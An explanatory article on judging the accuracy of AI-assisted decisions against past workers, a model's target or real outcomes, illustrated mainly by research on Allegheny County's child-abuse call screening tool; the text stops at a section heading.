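# Measuring the accuracy of AI-assisted human decisions: past workers, the model's target and real outcomes as standards

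## Three ways to say that an assisted decision was right

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing the output of a predictive model. The output may be a risk score, a suggested diagnosis or a plain yes or no, and the person is free to follow it or not. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on such decisions, with tasks that ranged from bail to cancer images to guessing the number of jelly beans in a picture. Researchers most often measured the quality of the decisions by their accuracy, which requires a correct answer to compare each decision with. They can count the jelly beans, but most consequential decisions have no answer that can be checked so directly, so researchers have to choose what to treat as correct.

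Suppose a neighbour calls a child-protection hotline to say that the two small children next door are often alone at night. The worker who takes the call can screen the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, which closes it. A model has computed a low risk score from the family's administrative records, but the worker screens the report in anyway because of something in the caller's account that isn't in any database. Such a departure from the model's recommendation is called an override.

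Evaluators could judge whether the override was right in three ways. They could ask what experienced screeners would have done with the same call. They could check whether the event that the model predicts, such as a foster-care placement within two years, happened. Or they could find out what happened to the children, for instance whether a hospital later treated either of them for an injury. These standards can disagree, so over a thousand calls the same advice can look helpful by one standard and harmful by another.

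### The standard and the comparator

Any claim that advice helped depends on the choice of a reference standard and a comparator, which people often confuse. The reference standard is what researchers use to judge whether a decision was right or wrong. The comparator is another way of making the decisions, whose score they compare with the score of the assisted decisions. It is usually unassisted decisions, made by people who do not see the advice. It can also be AI-alone decisions, made by following the model mechanically, or the system that an agency used before. If a hospital announces that its new software raised accuracy to 90 percent, a reader can ask which reference standard it used and what the earlier, lower figure measured.

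Whether AI assistance appears to improve decisions can depend on what the assisted decisions are compared with, even when the standard for a right decision stays the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. For 171 of the effect sizes, the experimenters had also measured the AI alone, and in those cases the combination did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis by the same group, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), defines human augmentation as beating the human alone and human-AI synergy as beating both the human alone and the AI alone. By these definitions, the experiments show augmentation on average, but not synergy.

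The experiments behind the synergy figure are a small and perhaps unusual subset. The pooled tasks also vary a good deal, with gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality all on one scale. Each experiment used its own measure of performance, and pooling the results does not correct a poor measure. Most of the argument about comparators assumes that the standard for a correct decision is settled.

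### Three benchmarks

A worker-based benchmark scores decisions by their agreement with human practitioners, using either practitioners' past decisions or the fresh judgement of a panel. For example, in *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) asked whether novices who practised child-maltreatment screening came to disagree with the AI in the way experienced workers do. Anyone who scores decisions this way assumes that practitioners are right often enough for agreement with them to be a sign of quality. The benchmark is attractive because practitioners use everything they know about a case, including information that was never entered in a database.

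A worker-based score, however, depends on which workers are asked. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims in which the researchers decided against an expert answer key because it would have been costly to make and would have varied with the experts. Also, if a whole profession makes the same mistake and the AI corrects it, a worker-based benchmark counts each correction as an error.

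A model-based benchmark scores decisions against the predictive target, which is the recorded event or label that developers trained the model to predict. It takes little extra work, because the model's dataset already holds the answer for every case. Anyone who uses it assumes that the decision is about that event or something close to it. Kawakami and colleagues point out that research on AI advice has concentrated on tasks where one label fits both the model's target and the human's goals, but that in social work, criminal justice and health care one label often does not fit both. For example, a child welfare hotline worker may send an investigator because a family needs help now, without expecting the children to end up in foster care. A benchmark based on foster care would score her poorly even though she was not trying to predict placement.

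An outcome-based benchmark scores decisions by what happened afterwards. Researchers choose an outcome because the decision-maker hopes to affect or anticipate it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child welfare, used children's later hospital admissions. This approach assumes that the outcome reflects the purpose of the decision and that somebody can find out what it was. Because of luck, a careful decision can turn out worse than a careless one. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Luck seems to be the biggest problem when researchers judge a single decision. It should largely even out over many cases and between groups that differ only in whether they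 saw the advice.

To score the decision on a hotline call by whether the child later entered foster care or was injured, researchers also need a rule that turns that event into a right answer. One such rule is that a child who was later placed in foster care should have been screened in, and any other child screened out. This rule is simple but rather hard to defend, since an investigation can be worthwhile for a child who never enters care.

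The three categories can overlap, depending on where the model's labels come from. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which a model emulates human judgement from tasks in which it is meant to discover patterns in outside events. When the labels are doctors' readings of X-rays, a model-based benchmark is really a worker-based one, drawn from a particular group of workers who may be long gone. When the labels are arrests or loan defaults, it resembles an outcome-based one, although developers may have chosen the event because it was already on record. People's choices shape even labels that seem objective. *Position* (2026), an essay on how such labels come about, describes engineers and their collaborators negotiating over the best ground truth for a task.

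### Agreement with the model's output

A model's target is the event it is supposed to predict, and its output is what it does predict. Scoring people against the target measures, for better or worse, whether they were right about something. Counting how often they agree with the output measures compliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets the formulas side by side:

- agreement fraction = decisions that match the model's output ÷ all decisions
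- switch fraction = decisions that the person changed to match the output ÷ decisions where the two at first disagreed
- accuracy = correct final decisions ÷ all decisions

Researchers can compute the agreement fraction and the switch fraction without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose a model is right about its target in 70 cases out of 100, and a worker copies it every time. Her agreement fraction is 100 percent, but her accuracy against the target is 70 percent. If the target is a poor guide to what matters, her accuracy by a better standard could be much higher or lower than 70 percent.

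Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported agreement fractions and eight reported switch fractions, but the reviewers note that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. Relying on AI can make decisions more or less accurate. In a study of X-ray interpretation, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, when the AI was correct, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after they saw its feedback. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points.

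Some measures are more informative than raw agreement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. A person who gives up a wrong answer for correct advice shows correct AI reliance, and one who keeps the wrong answer shows incorrect self-reliance. A person who gives up a right answer for wrong advice over-relies on the AI, and one who keeps the right answer shows correct self-reliance. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. All four categories depend on knowing which answer is correct, so they still require a reference standard.

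### What matters and what is on record

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, worked out how a model's target comes apart from the thing people care about. They drew a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with these variables:

- Y* is the thing that matters to the decision-maker and that nobody observes directly, such as medical need or job performance.
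- Y is the recorded proxy that the model predicts in its place, such as the cost of care or a supervisor's review.
- X is the data that the model sees, for example medical or lending records.
- Z is what only the human sees, for example a test result that has just come in, or what a caller says on the telephone.
- D is the decision, which can combine a human judgement and a model's prediction.

The human's judgement depends on both X and Z, while the model's prediction depends only on X. In many settings there is also an arrow from D to Y and Y*, because the decision affects both. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the cost of her care (Y) while improving her health (Y*). A model that uses cost as a measure of need would then wrongly rate her as sicker.

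A model-based benchmark compares D with Y. An outcome-based benchmark compares D with another recorded variable that, one hopes, is closer to Y*. A worker-based benchmark compares D with other people's decisions. None of the three compares D with Y* itself. Only the worker-based benchmark can include Z in its answer key through someone's judgement, provided that those people had access to Z.

Guerdan and colleagues describe five ways a proxy can mislead, which they collectively call target variable bias. The most familiar is outcome measurement error, a systematic gap between Y and Y*. Courts have records of arrests but not of undetected offences, so developers use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. If police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct, the proxy is less accurate for one group than for the other.

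Intervention effects arise because earlier decisions changed the recorded outcomes. Suppose a school tutors the pupils it expects to fail. Many of them pass because of the tutoring, and a model trained on the results learns to rate similar pupils as low-risk. The error is largest for high-risk people who respond best to help. Decision-makers also differ in which hypothetical they need to consider. The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a score for child-abuse calls, wanted to predict the risk to a child before the county intervenes. A judge considering bail wants to know the risk if the defendant goes free. Both are questions about potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to a person under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision.

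Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases decided one way, such as new arrests among released defendants, or foster-care placements among families that a hotline screened in. Selection bias concerns which people have these outcomes on record. When judges have denied bail more often to members of one group, the records include fewer released defendants from that group, and a model trained on those records to predict rearrest performs worse for its members.

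The last is confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influenced both the past decision and the outcome. Suppose doctors admit patients whose heart traces look alarming, but the traces are never entered in the database. The admitted patients will fare worse on average than those sent home, so admission will look harmful in the records. Statistical adjustment cannot fully correct this because the variable to adjust for is missing.

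All of these problems except measurement error arise only when the decision affects the outcome. A guess about the number of jelly beans in a jar does not change that number, so selective labels and the others cannot occur, and anything that only the human can see can only help, by adding what the model lacks. In a hotline or a courtroom, such private knowledge also shaped the historical data and so confounds them.

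To see how many experiments had faced these problems, Guerdan and colleagues took the studies in the survey by Lai and colleagues, added others up to 2022, and kept those on prediction-based decisions. Of the 72 studies, 66 (about 92 percent) assumed that the proxy equals the thing that matters, that the human and the model see the same information, and that decisions do not affect outcomes. Of the other six, two gave people information about houses that the model lacked, one dealt with measurement error in judging toxic comments, one with selection bias in hiring, and two with judges' concerns other than risk. No experiment manipulated intervention effects or examined several of the biases together.

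The count does not make the 66 results wrong. An experiment on jelly beans may be sound, but it does not justify treating every override at a welfare agency as a failure to listen to the model. According to Guerdan and colleagues, no experiment had yet separated justified scepticism about a model with a poorly chosen target from plain aversion to algorithms.

They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare in which one imagines a model that predicts its proxy perfectly and considers what worries remain. The test exposes a rather serious problem with benchmarks that use the model-based standard. Under that standard, such a model scores 100 percent on its own and every override is an error by definition, even if the proxy is foster care placement and the worker has just heard a child screaming in the background.

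### Counting the decisions that advice changed

The same arithmetic applies under any reference standard. Take a set of yes/no decisions, each of which exists in an unassisted and an assisted version, and compare both versions with the standard. In some cases both versions agree with it, and in some neither does. If only the assisted version agrees, advice has moved the decision in. If only the unassisted version agrees, advice has moved it out. Unassisted accuracy is then the share of cases where both agree plus the share moved out. Assisted accuracy is the share where both agree plus the share moved in. Subtract one from the other and the common part cancels:

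change in measured accuracy = share moved in − share moved out

Decisions that the advice did not change do not count toward its measured effect on accuracy. Because there are only two possible answers, each changed decision goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong by a given standard. The measured effect therefore cannot be larger than the share of decisions that changed, and advice helps, by that standard, if more than half of the changes are from wrong to right.

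Suppose a hotline handles 100 calls and advice changes 20 of the decisions. Three researchers score the same decisions, each using a different answer key.

| Reference standard | Unassisted accuracy | Moved in | Moved out | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past workers' decisions | 80% | 6 | 14 | 72% |
| The model's target | 60% | 15 | 5 | 70% |
| Later outcomes | 65% | 11 | 9 | 67% |

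The advice did harm when judged against past workers, a lot of good against the model's target and a little good against real outcomes. The results differ because the standards give different answers for some of the calls that changed. Each such change is a gain under one standard and a loss under another, which can widen the gap between their scores by two points in a set of 100. The scores against past workers and the model's target moved by −8 and +10 points, a gap of 18, so those two standards must differ on at least nine of the 20 changed calls. To settle whether the advice helped, one would have to look at the changed calls, since the other 80 stayed the same.

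The arithmetic also explains why a benchmark based on the model's target tends to favour advice. Suppose that in all 20 changes, a worker replaces her own answer with the model's. Judged by the model's target, each change then corrects an error if the model is right and introduces one if it is wrong. The score therefore rises if the model is right in more than half of these cases, and in the example it is right in 15 of 20. This tests the model's skill at predicting its target. It doesn't show whether the changes also bring decisions closer to good practice or better outcomes, because that depends on how the target is related to those things.

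The example assumes that every outcome is known and that the right answer for a call does not depend on the worker's decision. Real records seldom meet both conditions, as selective labels show. To count moves in and moves out separately, researchers also have to record each worker's first answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. If they instead compare workers who see the advice with workers who do not, they observe only the difference in accuracy between the groups and cannot tell which individual decisions the advice changed.

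*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) provides real numbers of this kind from 51 Hungarian high-school students who judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. In the assisted session, each student gave an answer, saw the verdict of a deliberately imperfect model, and answered again. The researchers scored the answers first against the labels of the public repository on which they had trained the model, and then against those of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. Four of the five biases do not arise here, because a knee's condition does not depend on what a student says about it. The remaining one is disagreement over the label.

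Judged by the repository's labels, the advice changed 184 of the 2,550 decisions from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, a gain of 4.9 percentage points. The panel graded 23 of the images as indeterminate. On the other 27, the students changed 101 decisions. By the repository's labels, 68 of these changes were corrections and 33 were new errors (+2.5 points). By the panel's labels, 61 were corrections and 40 were new errors (+1.5 points). Most of the original gain had come from the 23 indeterminate images, where the repository's labels gave 116 corrections and 26 new errors. When the researchers counted all 23 as negative, or all 23 as positive, they could no longer distinguish the overall benefit from zero.

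Measured over-reliance also changed, although the students had done nothing different. On the same 27 images, it was 11.4 percent by the repository's labels and 7.8 percent by the panel's. The panel's labels may also be wrong. Before they conferred, its three members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they graded more severely than the repository on average. Baltay and colleagues therefore treat the panel's labels as an alternative standard, not as a correction of the repository's.

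In their data, whether the assisted students did better than the model alone also depends on the standard. Against the repository's labels, the model scored 70 percent and the assisted students 65.3 percent, so the students would have scored higher by copying the model. Against the panel's labels, the assisted students scored 80.8 percent and the model 77.8 percent. That lead is fragile because it rests on the 27 images that the panel could classify. The panel found osteoarthritis in 21 of them, so a student who answered yes every time would also have scored 77.8 percent.

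## Child-abuse call screening judged by the model's own target

A hotline worker's decision can change whether a child enters foster care, whereas a student's opinion of a knee X-ray has no effect on the knee. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have screened child-abuse calls with advice from a predictive model since August 2016. Several research teams have scored their decisions against the events that the model predicts and reached different conclusions.

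### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS), which runs the hotline, says in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) that this applied to 17 percent of the county's reports in 2015. For the other reports, most of which allege neglect, staff decide whether to investigate. A screener questions the caller, looks the family up in the county's records, recommends a decision and runs the tool. A supervisor then reads the report and the tool's score and makes the final decision.

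The score runs from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The tool computes it from administrative records, such as earlier reports to the agency, jail bookings and use of mental-health services. Version 1, in use until late 2018, combined two models. The re-referral model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The placement model estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the report in. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report, so high scores were common.

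Version 2 predicts only placement. In a 2024 summary of research, Allegheny County DHS said it dropped re-referral as a target because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

Under version 1, a placement score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" screen-in, though a supervisor could override it by documenting a reason. The county has kept a similar default. When the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener now sees a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the software selects screen-in unless a supervisor changes it. Investigators never see the score. This matters when foster care is the benchmark, because a high score cannot directly persuade an investigator to seek a child's removal.

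### Workers against the tool alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions staff made with the tool's help to those the tool would have made alone. The county has never let the tool decide, but critics feared that the county might one day automate screening to save money. The study used reports from August 2016 to May 2018 over which staff had discretion. The data had 51,750 entries, one for each child in each report, and covered 33,613 children.

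The hypothetical AI-alone policy screens in every child with a score of 15 or above and screens out the rest. The tool's display changes from medium to high risk at 15, and this cut-off would have selected about as many children for investigation as the workers did. The workers had seen some wrong scores because of a glitch, so the researchers used recalculated ones.

Cheng and colleagues count screening in as right if the child is removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and screening out as right if neither happens. They describe earlier evaluations as using a different event for each decision. Screening in was right only if the child entered foster care within two years, and screening out was right only if nobody reported the child again within two years. The paper is not quite consistent about the window for new reports, because the researchers also write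 in a footnote that they chose two months to match the county's official evaluation. The re-referral model predicted two years ahead.

The older rule does not give every child one right answer. If a child is reported again but never enters care, either decision counts as wrong. If she enters care without another report, either counts as right. This complicates comparing two policies on the same children. If the rule used a single event, exactly one policy would be right whenever the two disagreed.

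By this rule, the AI-alone policy was right for 51.0 percent of children and the assisted workers were right for 46.5 percent. The published screen-in rates imply that the two disagreed about roughly 36 percent of the children, so the AI-alone policy was right in about 56 percent of those cases.

The paper's main result was that the AI-alone policy would have produced a larger racial gap in screening than the workers did. The policy would have screened in 71.0 percent of Black children and 51.0 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers screened in 61.8 and 52.8 percent, a gap of 9 points. The workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off the researchers tried, although a cut-off of 15 gives one of the tool's largest gaps. This result needs no reference standard, because it only compares the shares of Black and white children the county would investigate. For the same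 reason, it cannot show whether the extra investigations of Black children would have been justified, and Cheng and colleagues leave that question open.

### The county's corrected data

In April 2022, shortly before the paper was published, county staff told the researchers that the agency's analysts used a different dataset and different exclusions. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats all the calculations with the data the county then sent.

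The new analysis changed several things at once. The county supplied corrected identification numbers for children and a direct marker for families with an open case. New reports on such families do not belong in the comparison because staff have no real choice about them. The researchers had previously had to identify these reports from the recorded result of the call. The new analysis also left out reports from truancy courts, people who were not children, and reports that the intake office had not screened. The foster-care records and the recalculated scores came from new files. The new analysis had almost a third fewer entries than the old one.

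| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Entries (one child in one report) | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Accuracy, AI-alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, assisted workers | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Black / white children screened in, AI-alone | 71.0% / 51.0% | 67.9% / 50.0% |
| Black / white children screened in, assisted workers | 61.8% / 52.8% | 50.2% / 43.1% |

The corrected data still show a smaller racial gap for the workers (7.1 points) than for the tool alone (17.9 points). But the tool's 4.5-point lead in accuracy became a 2-point lead for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues therefore withdrew any conclusion about which is more accurate overall, even on the tool's own targets. They did not claim that the workers are more accurate, which seems right, since a result that reversed when the data were cleaned could reverse again. They also repeated two reasons for caution that better data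 would not remove: the decisions affect the outcomes, and the workers are not trying to predict those outcomes.

Part of the reversal may come from the difference in how many children the workers and the AI-alone policy screened in for investigation. In the original data, the workers screened in about 58 percent of Black and white children combined, and the policy about 62 percent. In the corrected data, the workers screened in about 47 percent and the policy about 59 percent, so the two rates are no longer similar.

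This matters because, when the event is uncommon, agencies that investigate fewer children tend to score higher on plain accuracy. Suppose the event occurs for 20 children in 100. By this rule, an agency that investigates 59 of the 100 makes at least 39 errors, even if it finds all 20. An agency that investigates 47 makes at least 27, and one that investigates nobody makes 20 and scores 80 percent. Plain accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well an agency distinguishes the children for whom the event will occur from the others.

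### How an investigation changes the outcome

Even with cleaner data, the AI-alone score would have a problem because the screening decision influences the outcome the model predicts. Children are usually removed from home only after an investigation, so screening a report in makes removal more likely. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues, "we're the only ones that can remove the children."

In the county's records for 2010 to 2014, 13 percent of screened-in children entered foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those screened out. Re-referral was less common among children screened in (45 percent) than among those screened out (53 percent). The difference in placements presumably arose partly because workers picked out the more worrying reports, and probably also because investigators who visit a home can find grounds for removal that would otherwise be missed.

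Each child has two potential outcomes, one with an investigation and one without, but the records contain only the outcome that followed the workers' actual decision. Researchers therefore have the outcome they need to score the AI-alone policy only when the policy agrees with the workers. Otherwise, they have to score it by what happened after the opposite decision.

Suppose the workers screened out 100 children whom the policy would have investigated. An investigation would have led to the removal of 12, but only five were removed without one. Scoring the policy from the records therefore counts seven of its right answers as wrong. Suppose also that callers would have reported 14 other children again after an investigation, but reported 20 again without one. The score then includes six right answers too many. The two errors nearly cancel in this example, but nobody knows the real numbers.

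The two errors again work in opposite directions for children whom the workers investigated but the policy would have left alone. A removal caused by the investigation counts against the policy, while a re-referral prevented by the investigation counts in the policy's favour. Counting only removals, as in version 2, would tend to make the tool alone look worse than it is. Because the rule here counts both events, the direction of the distortion is unclear, and the 51.0 and 48.4 percent could each be too high or too low.

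The workers' own score can be calculated without guessing at an outcome that never happened. It can still be partly self-fulfilling, because if an investigation leads to a removal, the decision to investigate counts as right.

The tool's developers had faced the same difficulty when they chose what to predict. They wrote in the county's documentation that they would ideally have followed children for whom the agency did nothing after the first report, much as researchers who predict hospital readmission use patients who got no follow-up care. No such records exist in child protection, so they made each prediction conditional on the screening decision. The tool predicts placement if a child is screened in and re-referral if the child is screened out. This makes clear which decision a prediction refers to, but not what would have happened under the other one.

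### A game that the workers are not playing

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Five screeners and two supervisors said that a second report does not necessarily mean a child is at risk. Some callers report a family out of spite. In one case the researchers saw, a divorced couple had reported each other three times, and none of the reports was substantiated. A second report may also concern something quite different from the first, so it would not show that screening out the first was a mistake.

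Four screeners and one supervisor objected to using foster care as a measure of abuse or neglect. Two screeners said children often enter care for other reasons, such as a teenager refusing to go home after a conflict with a parent. Cheng and colleagues did not check how common this is. The interviewees also said many families with real safety problems are never candidates for removal.

The staff the researchers observed did not try to predict either event. They wanted to know whether there was food in the fridge, whether the caregiver was using drugs and whether the child was often alone. In one case the tool gave a family its highest score, 20, but the screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. The model-based benchmark would count that decision as an error if the child later entered foster care.

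Cheng and colleagues conclude that comparisons of this kind may be scoring workers against a goal they are not pursuing. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes the same gap between a tool that uses foster care as a proxy for long-term maltreatment and workers who attend to the child's immediate safety. The interviews are limited as an explanation of the scores because they took place at least three years after the scored decisions, and the county had replaced version 1 by then.

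There is a good case for using removal as the target, since it is among the strongest signs of serious harm that an agency records. It normally means that staff feared for a child's safety and a court agreed. *Better Together?* describes the same target, used in a sister tool, as implying a high risk of maltreatment.

The obvious alternative targets were also worse. Deaths and critical injuries are far less ambiguous, but the developers found only 21 children in almost five years who died or were critically injured more than 50 days after a report. They rejected substantiation, an official finding that maltreatment occurred, because it was not very meaningfully defined for reports over which staff have discretion. Cheng and colleagues mention evidence that children with higher version 2 scores go to hospital with injuries more often, so the score seems to track harm outside the agency's records.

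The developers chose long-term risk as the model's target because screeners already concentrated on the allegation in front of them and could not easily see that risk. This is a reasonable argument for showing screeners the score, but a weaker one for grading them by it, because they still have to weigh other considerations, including the allegation itself.

The reply is also stronger for one kind of error than the other. If a court removes a child soon after the county screened out a report, the county may well have missed something. But an investigation that ends without a removal may have been unnecessary, or it may have got the family help that prevented a removal. A single accuracy figure weights both errors equally.

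### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, still judged decisions by whether children were later removed from their homes, but asked whether decisions made with the tool improved on the county's earlier ones. They call the comparison with the AI alone "purely theoretical" because the tool was not designed to work without human supervision. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool under contract to the county.

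The study covered 79,725 reports, from January 2010 to September 2019, that staff had discretion to screen in or out. A false negative is a report that staff screened out although a child on it entered foster care within six months. A false positive is one that staff screened in although no child on it entered foster care in that time. The study also used a second definition of a false positive, in which staff screened the report in but the investigation substantiated no allegation. The percentages below appear to be shares of all the reports studied in each group.

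| Type of error | Black children, before | Black children, after | White children, before | White children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then removal | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Screened in, no removal | 42.8% | 41.2% | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| Screened in, nothing substantiated | 24.8% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

False negatives fell by 11 percent for reports involving Black children and by 22 percent for those involving white children. False positives fell by 4 percent in both groups when judged by removals, and by 18 percent when judged by substantiation. Accuracy, based on false negatives and removal-based false positives combined, rose by just under two percentage points for each group.

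In a before-and-after comparison, other changes can look like the effect of the tool. In Cheng and colleagues' original data, the workers' accuracy fell from 49.7 percent before the tool was introduced to 46.5 percent afterward. But the accuracy of the AI-alone policy also fell, from 55.2 to 51.0 percent. That policy was identical in both periods, so the reports or their outcomes must have changed.

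Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for such trends in the reports that the law requires the county to investigate, which the tool could not have affected. The share of these investigations without a removal rose from 89.3 to 91.4 percent for Black children and from 94.2 to 95.7 percent for white children. False positives among the other reports fell against this trend, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

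But the same figures cast doubt on the falls in false negatives, because they imply that removals after mandatory investigations fell by about a fifth for Black children and a quarter for white children. If removals were becoming rarer across the county, fewer screened-out children would enter care whatever the screeners did. The falls in false negatives are no larger than these falls in removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues could not run the same check on false negatives, because the county never screens out a mandatory report.

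The default to investigate probably did catch some serious cases, but the size of the effect is uncertain. False negatives fell among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the default mostly applies, and stayed about the same at lower scores. A general decline in removals should have reduced false negatives at lower scores too, although removals are rarer there, so a decline would be harder to see.

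In the same high-risk group, false positives based on removal increased. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that this is probably acceptable, since a missed case can leave a child in serious danger and an investigation can bring services to a family. Their argument depends on a judgement about how serious each kind of error is relative to the other, which cannot be derived from foster-care records. False positives based on substantiation fell at every level of risk, but the tool's developers had thought substantiation too poorly defined to use as a target.

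They found that the gap in screen-in rates between reports involving Black children and those involving white children narrowed by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9, after the tool was introduced. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the tool alone would have widened the gap, because advice can narrow the gap in workers' decisions even if following it mechanically would widen it. The size of the improvement is less clear, since in the corrected data of Stapleton and colleagues, which cover a shorter period, the workers' gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points after it.

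### Scores that a glitch had miscalculated

If overrides were mostly noise, workers would override bad advice no more often than good advice. The glitch in version 1 let researchers test this. From August 2016 to December 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score workers saw sometimes differed, usually slightly, from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call these the shown score and the assessed score.

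The tool changed which reports staff screened in, although the overall share stayed at around 45 percent before and after its introduction. The screen-in rate rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports that met the condition for a mandatory screen-in, and fell among reports with low and moderate scores.

The workers did not simply follow the displayed score, though. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score the glitch had made too low, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Scores that were too high had less effect on behaviour, except at the top of the scale. Workers screened in 66 percent of all reports that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those that it marked by mistake. Overriding the mark required a supervisor's approval, so even mistaken marks had some influence on decisions.

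De-Arteaga and colleagues use an unusual reference standard. They count an override as a correction if it moves the decision towards the assessed score, which is the score the model would have produced without the fault. The test can therefore show that workers notice when the model has been fed bad data, but not that they are right to override a score the model computed properly, which is the point in dispute in the debate about accuracy.

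De-Arteaga and colleagues partly address this by checking whether the investigator later opened a case to provide services. Among the investigated reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the rest. The investigators had not seen the score, so they were not just agreeing with it. But opening a case is still a professional's judgement, and that judgement exists only for reports that somebody had screened in.

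The glitch did not affect reports at random, either. In a longer follow-up, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that they could partly predict the errors from a report's characteristics. Families with scores that were too low may have been more worrying in ways that any screener would have noticed even without the tool. After adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, they still found that workers avoided wrongly screening out reports with scores that were too low. They also found hints that staff deferred too readily when the screen wrongly marked a report as mandatory, but there were only 41 such reports.

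De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers could catch the errors because they had heard or read the allegation and could look up the family's correct records. Many had also learned to screen calls before the score was introduced. It is unclear whether newer staff would do as well.

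## Trainee screeners judged by what experienced workers decide

Newer staff in Allegheny County seem to have compensated for the glitch about as well as senior staff did. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared senior screeners, who had worked there before the tool arrived, junior screeners, who started afterwards, and temporary staff. The analysis adjusted for the displayed score and the features of the case, and excluded reports marked on screen as mandatory. When the glitch made a score too low, each group was 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen the report in than when the score was correct.

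Coping with faulty data is only a small part of what a new screener has to learn. Even when the tool works properly, she has to decide how much weight to give its score, and her trainers need some idea of what a good decision is. If the agency grades her by foster-care placements, she will learn to predict placements. Kawakami and colleagues instead compared trainees' decisions with those of experienced workers.

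### Practising with the tool

The study was a randomized online experiment in which novices practised screening maltreatment reports with an AI's advice. The practice was faster than learning on the job, and no real family depended on the answers. The novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. When they explained their decisions, they referred to the case narratives, which the model did not have. They also used the narratives to learn when to rely on the model's predictions.

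*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, a workshop paper by some of the same researchers (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022), gives the reasoning behind this choice of standard. It points out that existing measures of how well workers perform with the tool use the tool's own target, which assumes that workers should learn to act as the tool would. The paper recommends deciding what learners should be able to do and then how to measure it before designing the exercises, with workers involved throughout.

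It also outlines two exercises. In one, a worker sees the AI's prediction for a real past case, makes a decision and gets immediate feedback. In the other, she guesses the score the tool will give and learns how close she was. The second exercise teaches her how the tool behaves, so her guess only needs to be checked against the tool's score. Feedback in the first exercise requires a standard for judging whether her decision was right. A bad standard makes the results of an evaluation misleading, and in training it also teaches screeners the wrong thing.

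The experiment is good evidence that practice can change how novices use an AI's advice, but much weaker evidence that their decisions improved. That would follow only if the experienced workers were mostly justified in disagreeing with the AI. Two groups can also have similar patterns of disagreement with the AI, such as overriding high scores equally often, and still decide many individual calls differently.

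The training could have looked harmful by a different standard, such as accuracy against the tool's target. Suppose a trainee at first copies the tool on all 100 of her calls, and the tool is right about its target on 70. After practice, she overrides it on 20 calls, including 12 where it was right. Her accuracy against the target falls from 70 to 66 percent. But if experienced workers would also have overridden the tool on 20 calls, 15 of them the same as hers, her agreement with them rises from 80 to 90 percent.

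### Critical use and appropriate reliance

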